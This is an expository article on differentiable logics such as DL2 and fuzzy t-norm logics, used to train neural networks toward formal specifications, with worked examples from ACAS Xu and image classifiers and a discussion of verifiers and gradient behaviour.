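# Differentiable logics for training neural networks toward formal specifications

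## Specifications, verifiers and training losses

A differentiable logic is a rule that translates a logical statement about a neural network into a real-valued function that an optimiser can reduce during training. The statement might require that no small change to a photograph changes its label, or that an aircraft controller never ranks a certain manoeuvre last in a certain situation. The examples a network learns from seldom fully specify such requirements. Engineers who need a requirement to hold therefore have to train the network toward it and check that the network meets it for every input the requirement covers, not just the inputs they tried. Differentiable logics are used for the training, but how much they help with the checking is less obvious, and much of the research on them is about that question.

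### Networks, data and specifications

A neural network is a function f that takes a list of m numbers and returns a list of n numbers. For example, the inputs might be the brightness of each pixel in an image and the outputs one score per label. The label with the highest score is then usually the network's answer. The behaviour of f depends on adjustable numbers called weights, and training is a search for good weights.

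To guide the search, the trainer picks a prediction loss, a number that grows as the network's outputs move away from the labels in the training data. In regression, where the target is a quantity, this is often the squared error. In classification it is usually cross-entropy. *Differentiable Logics for Neural Network Training and Verification* (Slusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2022) defines cross-entropy as −Σ yᵢ log f(x)ᵢ, where yᵢ is the true probability of class i and f(x)ᵢ is the probability that the network assigns to it. If one label is certainly right, the sum reduces to the term for that label. The loss is then 0 when the network puts all its probability on that label, 0.69 when it puts half there, and larger when it puts less. Gradient descent computes how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it,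 and repeats this many times over the dataset.

That procedure involves only the inputs in the dataset. A specification reaches further. Its usual form is

for all inputs x, if P(x) then Q(f(x)).

The precondition P picks out the inputs that matter, and the postcondition Q constrains what the network may output on them. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) builds its training method on this form. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023), by the organisers of the field's annual tool competition, also uses it. For image classifiers, P often requires x to lie within a distance ε of some known image, and Q requires the label of that image to still get the highest score. This kind of property is local because it refers to a data point, which some properties do not.

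The oldest benchmark in the area is of this second kind. ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises on horizontal manoeuvres. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised doubts about fitting it into certified avionics, and then replaced the table with 45 small neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes. *Reluplex* (2017), which made these networks a standard test, describes each one as taking five measurements: the distance to the intruding aircraft, two angles and the two speeds. The network returns a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. Unusually, the lowest score marks the best action. The previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine options) determine which of the 45 networks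 is used.

The paper's second property, φ₂, covers an intruder that is far away and much slower than the aircraft. For all x, if the distance is at least 55,947.691 feet (about 17 kilometres), the aircraft's own speed is at least 1,145 feet per second and the intruder's speed is at most 60 feet per second, then the score for "clear of conflict" must not be the highest. Since low scores are good, "clear of conflict" must never be the worst-rated advice. The precondition is a set of bounds on the inputs. The postcondition is a disjunction, because at least one of the other four scores must be higher. A logic for training on properties like this one has to handle "or" as well as "and".

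The Reluplex team checked φ₂ on the 36 networks for which the previous advisory was not "clear of conflict". It held for one and failed for 35. They later judged the failures acceptable because the networks have a strong bias toward repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is distant. So a failed check can result from a badly chosen specification or a badly trained network, and someone who knows about aircraft has to decide which.

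Networks trained on data alone can violate specifications that were not part of their training, because the prediction loss depends on finitely many points, while P typically covers a continuum. Good behaviour at those points implies little about the space between them. Before ACAS Xu used neural networks, its certification had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, and even that many tests cannot rule out a bad advisory elsewhere in the input space. The gap between tested points and the full input space is even wider for images, since an image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs. Changes too small to matter in any one input can shift a score substantially when all 784 push it in the same direction.

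Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, put numbers on this. A plain two-layer network reached 88.2% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes. For a network of the same type they could prove that the label survives every perturbation up to ε = 0.1 on only 1.5% of 200 test images. On German traffic signs the figures were 92.4% and 0.5%. (The accuracies belong to networks with 100 neurons in the first layer. For the proofs the team cut that to 30, to keep the verifier's task manageable.)

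### What a verifier does

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a specification holds for every input in a region. It searches for a counterexample, which is an input x for which P(x) is true and Q(f(x)) is false. If it finds one, it returns "violated", and anybody can check the counterexample by running the network. If it proves that none exists, it returns "verified". If it can do neither, it returns "unknown". Papers often call the first two results SAT and UNSAT, which confuses newcomers because SAT ("satisfiable") means that a counterexample exists and the property has failed.

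Verification is hard because of the network's non-linear parts. A common one is the ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Once we fix whether each ReLU's input is positive, the network is a linear function and the problem is easy. But an ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so there can be up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations to check. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) attributes the exponential growth of the search to these choices, and the general problem is NP-complete.

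Several kinds of tools check whether a trained network meets a specification. SMT-based verifiers such as Reluplex and its successor Marabou write the network and the negated property as one set of logical and arithmetic constraints, then search for values that satisfy them all. Bound-propagation tools such as α,β-CROWN carry lower and upper bounds on the inputs through the network layer by layer, and prove the property if the resulting output bounds rule out a violation. When the bounds cannot settle a problem, branch-and-bound tools split it into smaller problems with tighter bounds and try again on each. Working tools combine these methods. Reluplex tightens bounds as it runs, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only after repeated attempts to repair it have failed. Its developers often found that after they split about 10% of the ReLUs, the bounds settled the rest.

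In practice, verifiers often return "unknown", sometimes because they run out of time. A companion property to φ₂ requires the "clear of conflict" score to stay at or below 1,500 under the same conditions. Reluplex proved it for 41 of the 45 networks, taking more than two and a half hours each on average, and timed out on the other four. Tool limitations are another cause. In *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024), a single robustness property gave an inconclusive result in one verifier, ran into unsupported operations in two more and produced a generic error in a fourth. Large networks are also harder to verify, and *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) puts the practical difficulty at more than a few million neurons.

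Rounding error could make even a "verified" result wrong. The Reluplex paper proves that its search rules never give a wrong answer, but the proof assumes exact arithmetic, and the program uses rounded floating-point numbers for speed. The developers measured the accumulated rounding error at regular intervals and reset the calculation when it exceeded one millionth. They acknowledged that this raises confidence without guaranteeing correctness.

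### Training, verifying and training again

Engineers usually verify ordinary software at the end, when the program is at least roughly right. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a specification language for networks, points out that neural networks often fail to learn the property from data, so the specification has to influence training too. The resulting loop is known as continuous verification. Engineers write the specification, train the network and run the verifier. If the proof fails, they retrain with the specification as part of the objective (or, as with φ₂, reconsider the specification) and verify again.

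Retraining of this kind is property-driven training. In the version that Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, use, the optimiser minimises

prediction loss + λ × (largest logical loss over the input region),

averaged over the training data. The logical loss is the number that a differentiable logic produces from the specification, and λ sets its weight against the prediction loss. An algorithm that hunts for violating inputs supplies an estimate of the "largest" value. Training and verification should start from one and the same formula, since otherwise a team may train for one property and try to prove another.

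Researchers need four metrics to judge the trained network. Prediction accuracy is the share of test points that the network labels correctly. The other three measure how well the network satisfies the specification, and their definitions come from Casadio and colleagues. Constraint accuracy is the share of random inputs, drawn from the region around each test point, at which the constraint holds. Constraint security is the share of test points for which an attack finds no violation in that region. The attack is typically projected gradient descent (PGD), which follows gradients toward a violation. Verified satisfaction is the share of test points for which a verifier proves the constraint over the whole region. These names vary between papers. For example, the 2019 paper that introduced DL2, an early differentiable logic for deep learning, uses "constraint accuracy" for what Casadio and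 colleagues call constraint security.

On the same test points, constraint security is never lower than verified satisfaction if the verifier is exact. Constraint security counts every region where the attack finds no violation. These include all the safe regions, where the constraint holds throughout, and any unsafe regions where the attack misses a violation, so constraint security is never below the true share of safe regions. An exact verifier never certifies an unsafe region but may leave some safe ones as unknown, so verified satisfaction is never above that share. A verifier with a rounding error could, in principle, certify a region in which an attack then finds a violation.

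The baselines of Flinkow and colleagues, networks trained on data alone, show how far apart the four numbers can be. The figures are percentages averaged over five training runs. The verifier had 30 seconds per query.

| Constraint and dataset | Prediction accuracy | Constraint accuracy | Constraint security | Verified satisfaction | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True digit keeps the highest score (MNIST, ε = 0.2) | 97.6 | 94.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
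| Score of true digit stays above a threshold (MNIST, ε = 0.1) | 97.6 | 99.9 | 19.3 | 2.0 | 14.2 |
| Clothing never outscored by footwear, or the reverse (Fashion-MNIST, ε = 0.1) | 87.4 | 99.9 | 35.8 | 19.0 | 1.8 |
| Exactly one of two opposite faces (photographs of dice, ε = 4/255) | 83.8 | 90.6 | 25.6 | 6.2 | 5.6 |

The networks in the first row classify handwritten digits almost perfectly, and random perturbations rarely break the constraint, yet the verifier found a violation around every image it checked. Random sampling is a poor way to search a space of 784 dimensions. In the third row, the attack failed on 35.8% of images, while the verifier either proved the constraint or reached no decision on 20.8%. The verifier ran on a random subset of the test set, so the comparison is approximate, but it suggests that the attack missed violations around roughly one image in seven.

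### From a verdict to a loss

A verifier's true-or-false verdict is of little direct use to gradient descent. Suppose a network gives three classes the scores (2.0, 1.5, 1.0) on some input, and the specification requires the third score to be the largest. This is a conjunction of two comparisons, since the third score must be at least the first and at least the second. Both fail, the first by 1.0 and the second by 0.5. If a small change in the weights moves the scores to (1.9, 1.5, 1.1), the shortfalls shrink to 0.8 and 0.4, but the specification is still false. As a function of the weights, the verdict is constant except for jumps where it flips, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives an optimiser no direction for changing the weights.

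A differentiable logic keeps the sizes of the shortfalls. It turns each comparison into a number and each connective ("and", "or", "not") into an operation on numbers. The difficulty is choosing the operations. One could add the shortfalls of 1.0 and 0.5, keep only the larger, or blend them more smoothly, and each choice sends a different signal back to the three scores. If only the larger is kept, the signal reaches only the first and third scores for as long as the first shortfall is larger.

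The direction of the scale differs from one logic to another. As Slusarz and colleagues explain, DL2 assigns values from 0 upward, and only 0 means true. Fuzzy logics use the interval from 0 to 1, with 1 for complete truth. The version of signal temporal logic used in training allows any real number and treats positive values as true. Quantitative linear logic, which Flinkow and colleagues proposed in 2026, also allows any real number, but treats zero and negative values as true. It is safest to distinguish a logical loss, which falls as the specification comes closer to holding, from a truth value, which rises. To train on a truth value, one must first negate it or subtract it from 1. Without this distinction, numbers are easy to misread, since a value of 1 means a violation in DL2, complete truth in a fuzzy logic, and a constraint that holds with some margin in signal temporal logic.

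## DL2: a loss that is zero exactly when the constraint holds

DL2 (Deep Learning with Differentiable Logic) adds the shortfalls of constraints joined by "and" and multiplies those of constraints joined by "or". Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *DL2* as a system for both training networks and searching them for inputs with particular properties. Later work uses it as a standard comparison. Its rules fit in a short table, and its main guarantee has a short proof.

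### The translation

The building blocks are terms. A term is any real-valued expression that has a gradient almost everywhere, such as a constant, one of the network's scores or the sum of several output probabilities. Two terms with ≤, <, = or ≠ between them form a comparison, and "and", "or" and "not" combine comparisons into larger constraints. Writing L(A) for the loss of a constraint A, the rules are:

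| Constraint | DL2 loss |
|---|---|
| t ≤ t′ | max(t − t′, 0) |
| t ≠ t′ | ξ if t equals t′, otherwise 0 |
| t = t′ | the loss of "t ≤ t′ and t′ ≤ t" |
| t < t′ | the loss of "t ≤ t′ and t ≠ t′" |
| A and B | L(A) + L(B) |
| A or B | L(A) × L(B) |
| not A | rewrite A first (see below) |

Here ξ is a positive constant. Fischer and colleagues set it to 1 and found that the value made little difference. Flinkow and colleagues mistakenly swap the sum and the product in the overview table of their *General Framework* paper. With a product for "and", a conjunction would have loss 0 whenever any one of its parts held.

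In the running example, where the third of the scores (2.0, 1.5, 1.0) should be the largest, the conjunction has loss 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.5. Its gradient with respect to the scores is (1, 1, −2), so gradient descent lowers the first two scores equally and raises the third by twice as much. At (1.9, 1.5, 1.1), the loss falls to 1.2.

If the third score only had to match or exceed one of the other two, the loss would be the product, 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.5. The gradient of a product with respect to one factor is the other factor, so the gradient is 1.0 for the comparison that is off by 0.5 and 0.5 for the one that is off by 1.0. This is sensible for a disjunction, where fixing the part that is closer to holding is enough.

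The loss of a negated statement cannot be computed from the DL2 loss of the original statement, because all true statements have loss 0, however wide or narrow their margin. For example, "1 ≤ 1.01" and "1 ≤ 3" both have loss 0, but their negations are false by 0.01 and 2. *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2023) attributes DL2's restricted treatment of negation to this choice of scale. DL2 therefore removes negations by rewriting the formula before translating it into a loss. "Not (A and B)" becomes "not A or not B", "not (A or B)" becomes "not A and not B", double negations cancel, and "not (t ≤ t′)" becomes "t′ < t".

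This works because DL2's language includes comparisons. In *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026) identify this as what distinguishes DL2 from the other logics they compare, and argue that it gives DL2 more control over how comparisons behave.

### Why a loss of zero means that the constraint holds

Theorem 1 of the DL2 paper states that L(A) = 0 if and only if A is satisfied. Fischer and colleagues say this follows from the construction. The full argument is an induction on the structure of the formula, which also shows that the loss is never negative. Rewriting removes all negations without changing the formula's meaning, so only comparisons, conjunctions and disjunctions remain.

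The loss for t ≤ t′ is max(t − t′, 0), which is never negative and is 0 exactly when t ≤ t′. The loss for t ≠ t′ is the positive number ξ when the terms are equal and 0 when they differ. Equality and strict inequality are conjunctions of these two kinds of comparison, so the next step covers them.

Suppose the claim holds for A and for B. Then L(A) and L(B) are non-negative, so L(A) + L(B) is also non-negative, and it is 0 exactly when both terms are 0, meaning that A and B both hold. This step needs non-negativity, since −1 and 1 also add up to 0. The product L(A) × L(B) is non-negative too, and it is 0 exactly when at least one factor is 0, meaning that A or B holds. Every formula combines finitely many comparisons in these two ways, so the claim holds for every formula.

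The theorem applies to a single input and a single set of weights. As Ślusarz and colleagues point out, DL2 has no "for all" in its language, and training uses a PGD search for violating inputs in its place. The theorem also gives no guarantee when the loss is small but positive, which matters because training seldom brings the loss to exactly zero.

The theorem applies more directly to searching for inputs, because the weights stay fixed and a loss of zero means the search has succeeded. DL2 includes a query language for this, modelled on the database language SQL. For instance, a user can ask for an image that the network labels as a truck and that differs from a given photo of a deer by less than 25 brightness levels in every pixel. The system turns the conditions into a loss and minimises it until it reaches zero or two minutes have passed. Three of the 18 query templates that Fischer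 and colleagues tested combined target labels with a limit on the distance from a given image. The system solved 29 of 30 such queries on handwritten digits but only 2 of 30 on ImageNet, a collection of much larger photographs. Unlike a proof from a verifier, a timeout does not show that no input satisfies the query.

### The contrast with probabilistic soft logic

For training, the loss needs a slope as well as zeros in the right places. Fischer and colleagues illustrate this with probabilistic soft logic (PSL), an older system that works with values between 0 and 1. Their toy constraint requires two numbers in that range, x₀ and x₁, to both equal 1.

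For PSL, the DL2 paper gives the expression max(x₀ + x₁ − 1, 0). The paper calls it a loss, but it equals 1 at the target, so it is a truth value. Subtracting it from 1 gives a loss with the same flat regions. At the point (0.2, 0.2), x₀ + x₁ − 1 is −0.6, so the expression is 0 and stays 0 under any small change. The gradient is (0, 0), so the optimiser is stuck even though the constraint is false. The same happens wherever x₀ + x₁ < 1, which is half of all possible pairs.

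DL2's loss for the constraint "x₀ = 1 and x₁ = 1" is |x₀ − 1| + |x₁ − 1|. At (0.2, 0.2), the loss is 1.6 and its gradient is (−1, −1), so gradient descent raises both x₀ and x₁, which is a clear advantage for conjunctions like this one.

### Where the size of the loss misleads

When the loss is not zero, it depends on the constraint's wording as well as its meaning. If the running example lists the first comparison twice, the loss rises from 1.5 to 2.5 and that comparison's contribution to the gradient doubles. Repeating a part of a disjunction squares that part's loss, so 0.5 becomes 0.25. Fischer and colleagues exploit this sensitivity. When a query requires the largest entry of a list to stay below a limit, DL2 translates it as "every entry must stay below the limit". The two statements are equivalent, but the first gives a gradient only for the largest entry, while the second gives one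 for every entry over the limit. This change made the search much faster.

Disjunctions, whose losses are products, are harder to optimise than conjunctions, whose losses are sums. Two violations of 0.01 give a disjunction a loss of 0.0001, and the gradient with respect to each violation is only 0.01, compared with 1 in a conjunction. If other terms in the objective have opposing gradients, the disjunction may have almost no effect on training. With many alternatives, the product can even round to zero. Twenty comparisons that each fail by 0.005 have a product of about 10⁻⁴⁶, which is too small for standard single-precision arithmetic, so a false constraint would be treated as satisfied.

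Large violations distort the loss in the other direction. If two comparisons fail by 3 and 2, the loss is 5 for "and" but 6 for "or", although "or" is the weaker demand. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, describe the general problem as a lack of monotonicity, the property that if one statement implies another, the implied statement never has the larger loss. Their own method is monotonic and builds on the maximum for "and" and the minimum for "or".

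They also object that products create extra points where the gradient is zero. For the constraint "v = 1 or v = 2 or v = 3", they put two of these points at 1.5 and 2.5, though differentiating the product gives about 1.42 and 2.58. The points are peaks of the loss, so gradient descent would normally move away from them. This seems a smaller problem than the weak gradients close to a solution.

The loss also depends on the units. Suppose a controller must satisfy one limit on distance and another on speed. Converting the distance from feet to metres turns a violation of 100 into 30.5, so the distance limit loses more than two thirds of its weight relative to the speed limit. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2024), in *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints*, make a related point about scale. One might want "21 ≤ 20" and "21,000 ≤ 20,000" to count as equally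 bad, since both are off by 5%, but DL2 gives them losses of 1 and 1,000. The logic does not determine which behaviour is right, so whoever writes the specification has to choose the scales.

DL2's loss for strict inequality has a different weakness. The loss of t < t′ is max(t − t′, 0), plus ξ if the two terms are equal. With ξ = 1, the loss is 0.001 when t exceeds t′ by 0.001, but it jumps to 1 at an exact tie, even though a tie is closer to satisfying the constraint. The added term is constant on both sides of the tie, so it never gives the optimiser a useful gradient. Exact ties are rare in practice, which may be why the value of ξ made so little difference. A margin is more helpful because the loss then keeps falling past the tie until the margin is met. Fischer and colleagues use one when they require a picture of a car to score higher for "truck" than for "dog" by at least a set amount.

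### Implication and the easy way out

DL2 treats "if A then B" as "not A or B". The loss is therefore the product of the losses for "not A" and B, and the optimiser can reduce it by making A false.

The scores (2.0, 1.5, 1.0) from before violate the rule "if the first score is at least 1.8, the third must be at least the second". The premise would be false if the first score fell by slightly more than 0.2, and the conclusion is off by 0.5, so the loss is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Its gradient pushes the first score down with strength 0.5, but pushes the second and third scores with strength only 0.2. Training is therefore more likely to make the premise false than to make the conclusion true, although the rule's author probably had the second outcome in mind.

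Li and colleagues saw this in an experiment with handwritten digits. They removed the labels of all the sixes from the training data and supplied a rule instead: if the network reads an image as a 9 when it is upside down, the image is a 6. After training with DL2, the network satisfied the rule on 91.3% of the sixes in the test set but labelled none of them as a 6. It had learned not to read the rotated images as nines. Its overall accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without the rule. Three other existing methods failed in the same way, so DL2's product cannot be the whole explanation. Li and colleagues' own method, which learns how much weight to give each side of the "or", labelled 97.7% of the sixes correctly.

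DL2's original rule for implication rewrites the negated premise as a comparison, and the gradient then acts on it directly. In their comparison of logics, Flinkow and colleagues instead use the formula (1 − x) × y for implication, and conclude from it that DL2 can never make a premise less true.

### The first experiments

Two of the original experiments need no search for violating inputs, so they test the translation largely on its own. The first used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes divided into 20 groups. The "people" group, for example, contains baby, boy, girl, man and woman. The constraint required the total probability of every group to be either very low or very high, so that a network that could not tell a boy from a man would still assign a high probability to "people". Fischer and colleagues gave the network labels for only 20% of the training images and applied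 the logical loss to another 60% without labels.

Prediction accuracy rose from 45.20% to 47.40%, and the share of test images that satisfied the constraint rose from 74.80% to 90.85%. At the time, this was good evidence that a logical constraint could make unlabelled data useful for training. However, the gain in accuracy is small, and the paper doesn't report how much the results varied across repeated runs.

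Later tests of the same idea had mixed results. Li and colleagues trained three types of network with a slightly stricter version of the constraint and averaged the results over five runs. DL2 raised constraint satisfaction from 48.5% to 78.4% on one and from 39.7% to 62.2% on another. On the third, VGG16, which Fischer and colleagues had used, satisfaction fell from 63.0% to 31.2%. This suggests that the original gain depends on the details of training, though it is not a failed replication, because Li and colleagues were promoting a rival method and used different amounts of data.

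The second experiment trained a network without labels to predict the shortest distance from one node of a 15-node graph to each of the others, where every edge has length 1. The constraint set the starting node's distance to 0, ruled out negative distances, and let the distance rise by at most 1 along any edge. As printed, the formula also requires the distance to rise by exactly 1 along at least one edge in the whole graph, which many wrong answers would satisfy. The team presumably meant that every node except the start must have a neighbour whose distance is exactly 1 less. With that condition, only the true distances satisfy the full constraint.

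The network trained on this constraint reached a mean squared error of 0.1030, compared with 0.0895 for a network trained on the correct distances and 0.6680 for a baseline that always answered 1. Coming close to the supervised network is more impressive than beating the constant baseline, which is easy. But the small gap is less surprising if the constraint determines the answer completely, because it then carries the same information as the labels.

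Li and colleagues tried a harder version in which edges had lengths from 1 to 9. They trained on correct distances and added two constraints: the distance from A to B must equal the distance from B to A, and a detour through a third node must not be shorter. DL2 raised constraint satisfaction from 43.9% to 65.3%, but the mean squared error also rose, from 8.90 to 14.21. A network that outputs 0 for every pair of nodes would satisfy both constraints, so in this task a lower logical loss need not bring the predictions closer to the true distances.

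## Fuzzy logics as training losses

Logicians developed fuzzy logics to reason about vague statements such as "this person is tall", long before anyone trained neural networks with them. Unlike DL2, fuzzy logics can negate a statement directly, because their truth values range from 0 (completely false) to 1 (completely true). If A has the truth value a, then "not A" has the value 1 − a. In their comparison of logics, Flinkow and colleagues turn a truth value into a loss by subtracting it from 1.

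van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, studied how a large collection of fuzzy operators behaves under gradient descent, and found many of them, including some of the best known, unsuitable. In their setting the network supplies the truth values itself. If a classifier gives an image a probability of 0.9 for "chair", then "this is a chair" has the truth value 0.9. Specifications mostly compare scores with each other or with a limit, so they need one more step.

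### "And", "or" and "if"

A fuzzy logic starts from a t-norm, a function T that computes the truth value of "A and B" from the truth values a and b of A and B. The order and grouping of the statements must not affect the result, the result must never fall when a or b rises, and T(1, a) must equal a. "Or" then follows from the rule that "A or B" means "not (not A and not B)", which gives the function 1 − T(1 − a, 1 − b), called the dual t-conorm.

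Fuzzy logics commonly define "if A then C" in one of two ways. An S-implication treats it as "not A or C". An R-implication takes the largest value b for which T(a, b) is at most c. With the product t-norm, for example, T(a, b) = ab, so the largest b is c/a, capped at 1. Every R-implication equals 1 when a ≤ c, so the last column of the table covers only a > c.

| Logic | A and B | A or B | S-implication | R-implication, if a > c |
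|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | min(a, b) | max(a, b) | max(1 − a, c) | c |
| Łukasiewicz | max(a + b − 1, 0) | min(a + b, 1) | min(1 − a + c, 1) | 1 − a + c |
| Product | ab | a + b − ab | 1 − a + ac | c/a |
| Yager (p ≥ 1) | max(1 − ((1−a)ᵖ + (1−b)ᵖ)^(1/p), 0) | min((aᵖ + bᵖ)^(1/p), 1) | min(((1−a)ᵖ + cᵖ)^(1/p), 1) | 1 − ((1−c)ᵖ − (1−a)ᵖ)^(1/p) |

Three of the implications have names of their own: Kleene-Dienes for Gödel's S-implication, Reichenbach for the product's S-implication and Goguen for the product's R-implication.

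The conjunctions are easier to compare as losses. If A and B have truth values a and b, their shortfalls are 1 − a and 1 − b. Gödel's loss is the larger shortfall. Łukasiewicz's is the sum of the two, as in DL2, but capped at 1. Yager's with p = 2 is the square root of the sum of their squares, also capped at 1. Yager's loss equals Łukasiewicz's at p = 1 and approaches Gödel's as p grows.

In the traditional versions of Gödel and product logic that Affeldt and colleagues formalise, the negation "not A" is 1 if a is 0, and 0 otherwise. That function is flat almost everywhere, so van Krieken and colleagues use 1 − a throughout.

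### Giving a comparison a truth value

Fuzzy logics usually have no way to compare real numbers. Ślusarz and colleagues added one, and Flinkow and colleagues adapted it to work on any two numbers that are not both zero:

truth value of "x ≤ y" = 1 − max(x − y, 0) / (|x| + |y|).

In the running example, the third of the scores (2.0, 1.5, 1.0) should be the largest. Comparing it with the first score gives a truth value of 1 − 1.0/3.0 = 0.667, and comparing it with the second gives 1 − 0.5/2.5 = 0.8. The four logics combine these values into a conjunction as follows, where a slope is the rate at which the conjunction's truth value rises with that of one comparison.

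| Logic | Truth value | Loss | Slope for the first comparison | Slope for the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 0.667 | 0.333 | 1 | 0 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.467 | 0.533 | 1 | 1 |
| Product | 0.533 | 0.467 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Yager, p = 2 | 0.611 | 0.389 | 0.86 | 0.51 |

The formula measures a violation relative to the size of the numbers, so changing the units makes no difference. Unlike in DL2, "21 ≤ 20" and "21,000 ≤ 20,000" are equally bad violations, and both have a truth value of 1 − 1/41 ≈ 0.976.

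The drawback is that the result depends on where zero lies. Adding the same constant to all of a classifier's scores doesn't change their ranking, the probabilities the network derives from them, or DL2's loss. But adding 100 to the scores in the example raises the two truth values to 0.995 and 0.998, so the violation almost disappears. Subtracting 1.2 instead gives (0.8, 0.3, −0.2), and both truth values drop to 0. When x is positive and y is negative, x − y equals |x| + |y|, so the truth value and its gradient are both 0, however large the violation is.

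Most of Flinkow and colleagues' experiments use probabilities, which avoid this problem because they are never negative. One experiment instead required the raw score of the true digit to be at least 3.0. By the formula, the logical loss has no gradient while that score is negative, so the prediction loss must first raise the score above zero.

Ślusarz and colleagues use the relative formula in their worked example, but the tables in their paper use the function tanh, which rises from 0 toward 1 as the difference between the two numbers grows. The truth value of "5 ≤ 3" is 0.75 with the relative formula and about 0.04 with tanh. In the running example, tanh gives truth values of 0.24 and 0.54, which add up to less than 1, so the Łukasiewicz conjunction falls from 0.467 to 0 and loses its gradient.

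Flinkow and colleagues tested DL2 and fuzzy logic on a constraint with a single comparison and no connectives, so the two differed only in how they translated the comparison. The constraint required that no output probability change by more than 0.1 when the image changes slightly. On MNIST, constraint security was 0.02% without a logical loss, 80.82% with DL2 and 93.47% with the fuzzy comparison. On Fashion-MNIST, the figures were 0.02%, 58.14% and 86.89%. Prediction accuracy was lower with the fuzzy comparison than with DL2, by about 2 points on MNIST and 4 on Fashion-MNIST.

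The slopes suggest a partial explanation. If the largest change in probability is v, DL2's loss has a slope of 1 for every v above 0.1. The fuzzy loss has a slope of 0.2/(v + 0.1)², which is 5 at v = 0.1 and 0.56 at v = 0.5. It therefore pushes hardest on small violations, which are closest to being fixed. The team also used an algorithm that rebalanced the two losses during training, which may have contributed, and they don't report how much the results vary between runs.

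### Where the gradient disappears

*Logic Tensor Networks* (2020), which builds on van Krieken and colleagues' analysis, lists three problems that fuzzy operators can cause in training: the gradient may reach only one part of a formula, vanish, or explode.

Gödel's minimum has the first fault, which is why the slope in the running example is 0. Van Krieken and colleagues prove that a formula built only from operators with this fault also passes its gradient to at most one part, however long the formula is.

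The optimiser can also get stuck. For example, the formula "(A or B) and (not A or C)" might start with truth values a = 0.4, b = 0.2 and c = 0.1. The first bracket is less true than the second, so gradient ascent raises a. Once a passes 0.5, the second bracket becomes the less true one and the direction reverses, so a hovers around 0.5 while b and c never move. From random starting values, gradient ascent found a complete solution for this formula 88.8% of the time.

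The Łukasiewicz conjunction of a and b is flat whenever a + b is below 1, which is half of all possible pairs. With n parts, only 1 in n! combinations of truth values has a gradient. Keeping one of ten labels on top takes nine comparisons, so the fraction is 1 in 9!, or 1 in 362,880. This overstates the problem for specifications because it treats all combinations as equally likely, while in practice many of the nine comparisons hold and have no shortfall from 1. The conjunction has a gradient if the shortfalls of the others add up to less than 1, though five comparisons at 0.8 already reach that limit. Yager's conjunction with p = 2 is flat for about 21% of pairs, and for a larger share when there are more parts.

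The product ab has a gradient almost everywhere, and among these four it is the only conjunction with shadow-lifting, meaning that an improvement in either part raises the whole. But its slope with respect to each part equals the value of the other part. If both are 0.1, both slopes are 0.1, so the gradient is smallest where the conjunction is furthest from true. Taking the negative logarithm solves this, because the loss becomes −log a − log b, whose slope for a part at 0.1 has size 10. When the truth values are the probabilities of correct labels, this is the cross-entropy loss. The logarithm takes values outside the interval from 0 to 1, so it only works for a conjunction that is not part of a larger formula.

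Disjunctions have a more serious problem, because some of these logics can treat one as completely true when every comparison in it is false. Suppose the third score only had to match or exceed one of the other two. Both comparisons are false, but their truth values, 0.667 and 0.8, add up to more than 1, so the Łukasiewicz disjunction is completely true, with a loss of 0 and no gradient. Yager's with p = 2 gives the same result, while Gödel's gives 0.8 and the product's 0.933. For positive numbers, the relative formula gives "x ≤ y" a truth value above 0.5 whenever y exceeds a third of x, so two fairly clear violations can add up to complete truth. The ACAS Xu property φ₂ is a disjunction of four comparisons, so the Łukasiewicz version is a poor choice for it.

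Yet Łukasiewicz logic did best when Flinkow and colleagues trained on a constraint with disjunctions, which required the total probability of each group of German traffic signs to be at most 0.02 or at least 0.98. Constraint security rose from 63.61% to 88.61% with DL2 and to between 92.77% (product) and 94.21% (Łukasiewicz) with the fuzzy logics. The two alternatives are so far apart that a group's total can hardly be close to both. At a total of 0.5, their truth values are 0.08 and 0.68, which sum to less than 1, so the Łukasiewicz disjunction keeps its gradient. The fuzzy logics' results are also too close together to rank the logics.

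### Implications and false premises

In a specification of the form "for all inputs x, if P(x) then Q(f(x))", the premise P depends only on the input, so changing the weights cannot make it true or false. The choice of implication matters when Q itself contains an "if" about the network's outputs.

Van Krieken and colleagues use the rule "all ravens are black" to explain the difficulty. If a network classifies an object as a raven but not as black, training can raise its confidence in "black", which is reasoning forward from the premise (modus ponens), or lower its confidence in "raven", which is reasoning back from the false conclusion (modus tollens). Non-black things that aren't ravens far outnumber ravens, so the second correction is usually the right one. If an operator only allows the first, training teaches the network to classify non-black objects as black.

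The next table shows the two pushes when the network gives "raven" 0.1 and "black" 0. The sensible correction is to lower "raven".

| Implication | Upward push on "black" | Downward push on "raven" |
|---|---|---|
| Kleene-Dienes | 0 | 1 |
| Reichenbach | 0.1 | 1 |
| Łukasiewicz | 1 | 1 |
| Gödel R-implication | 1 | 0 |
| Goguen | 10 | 0 |

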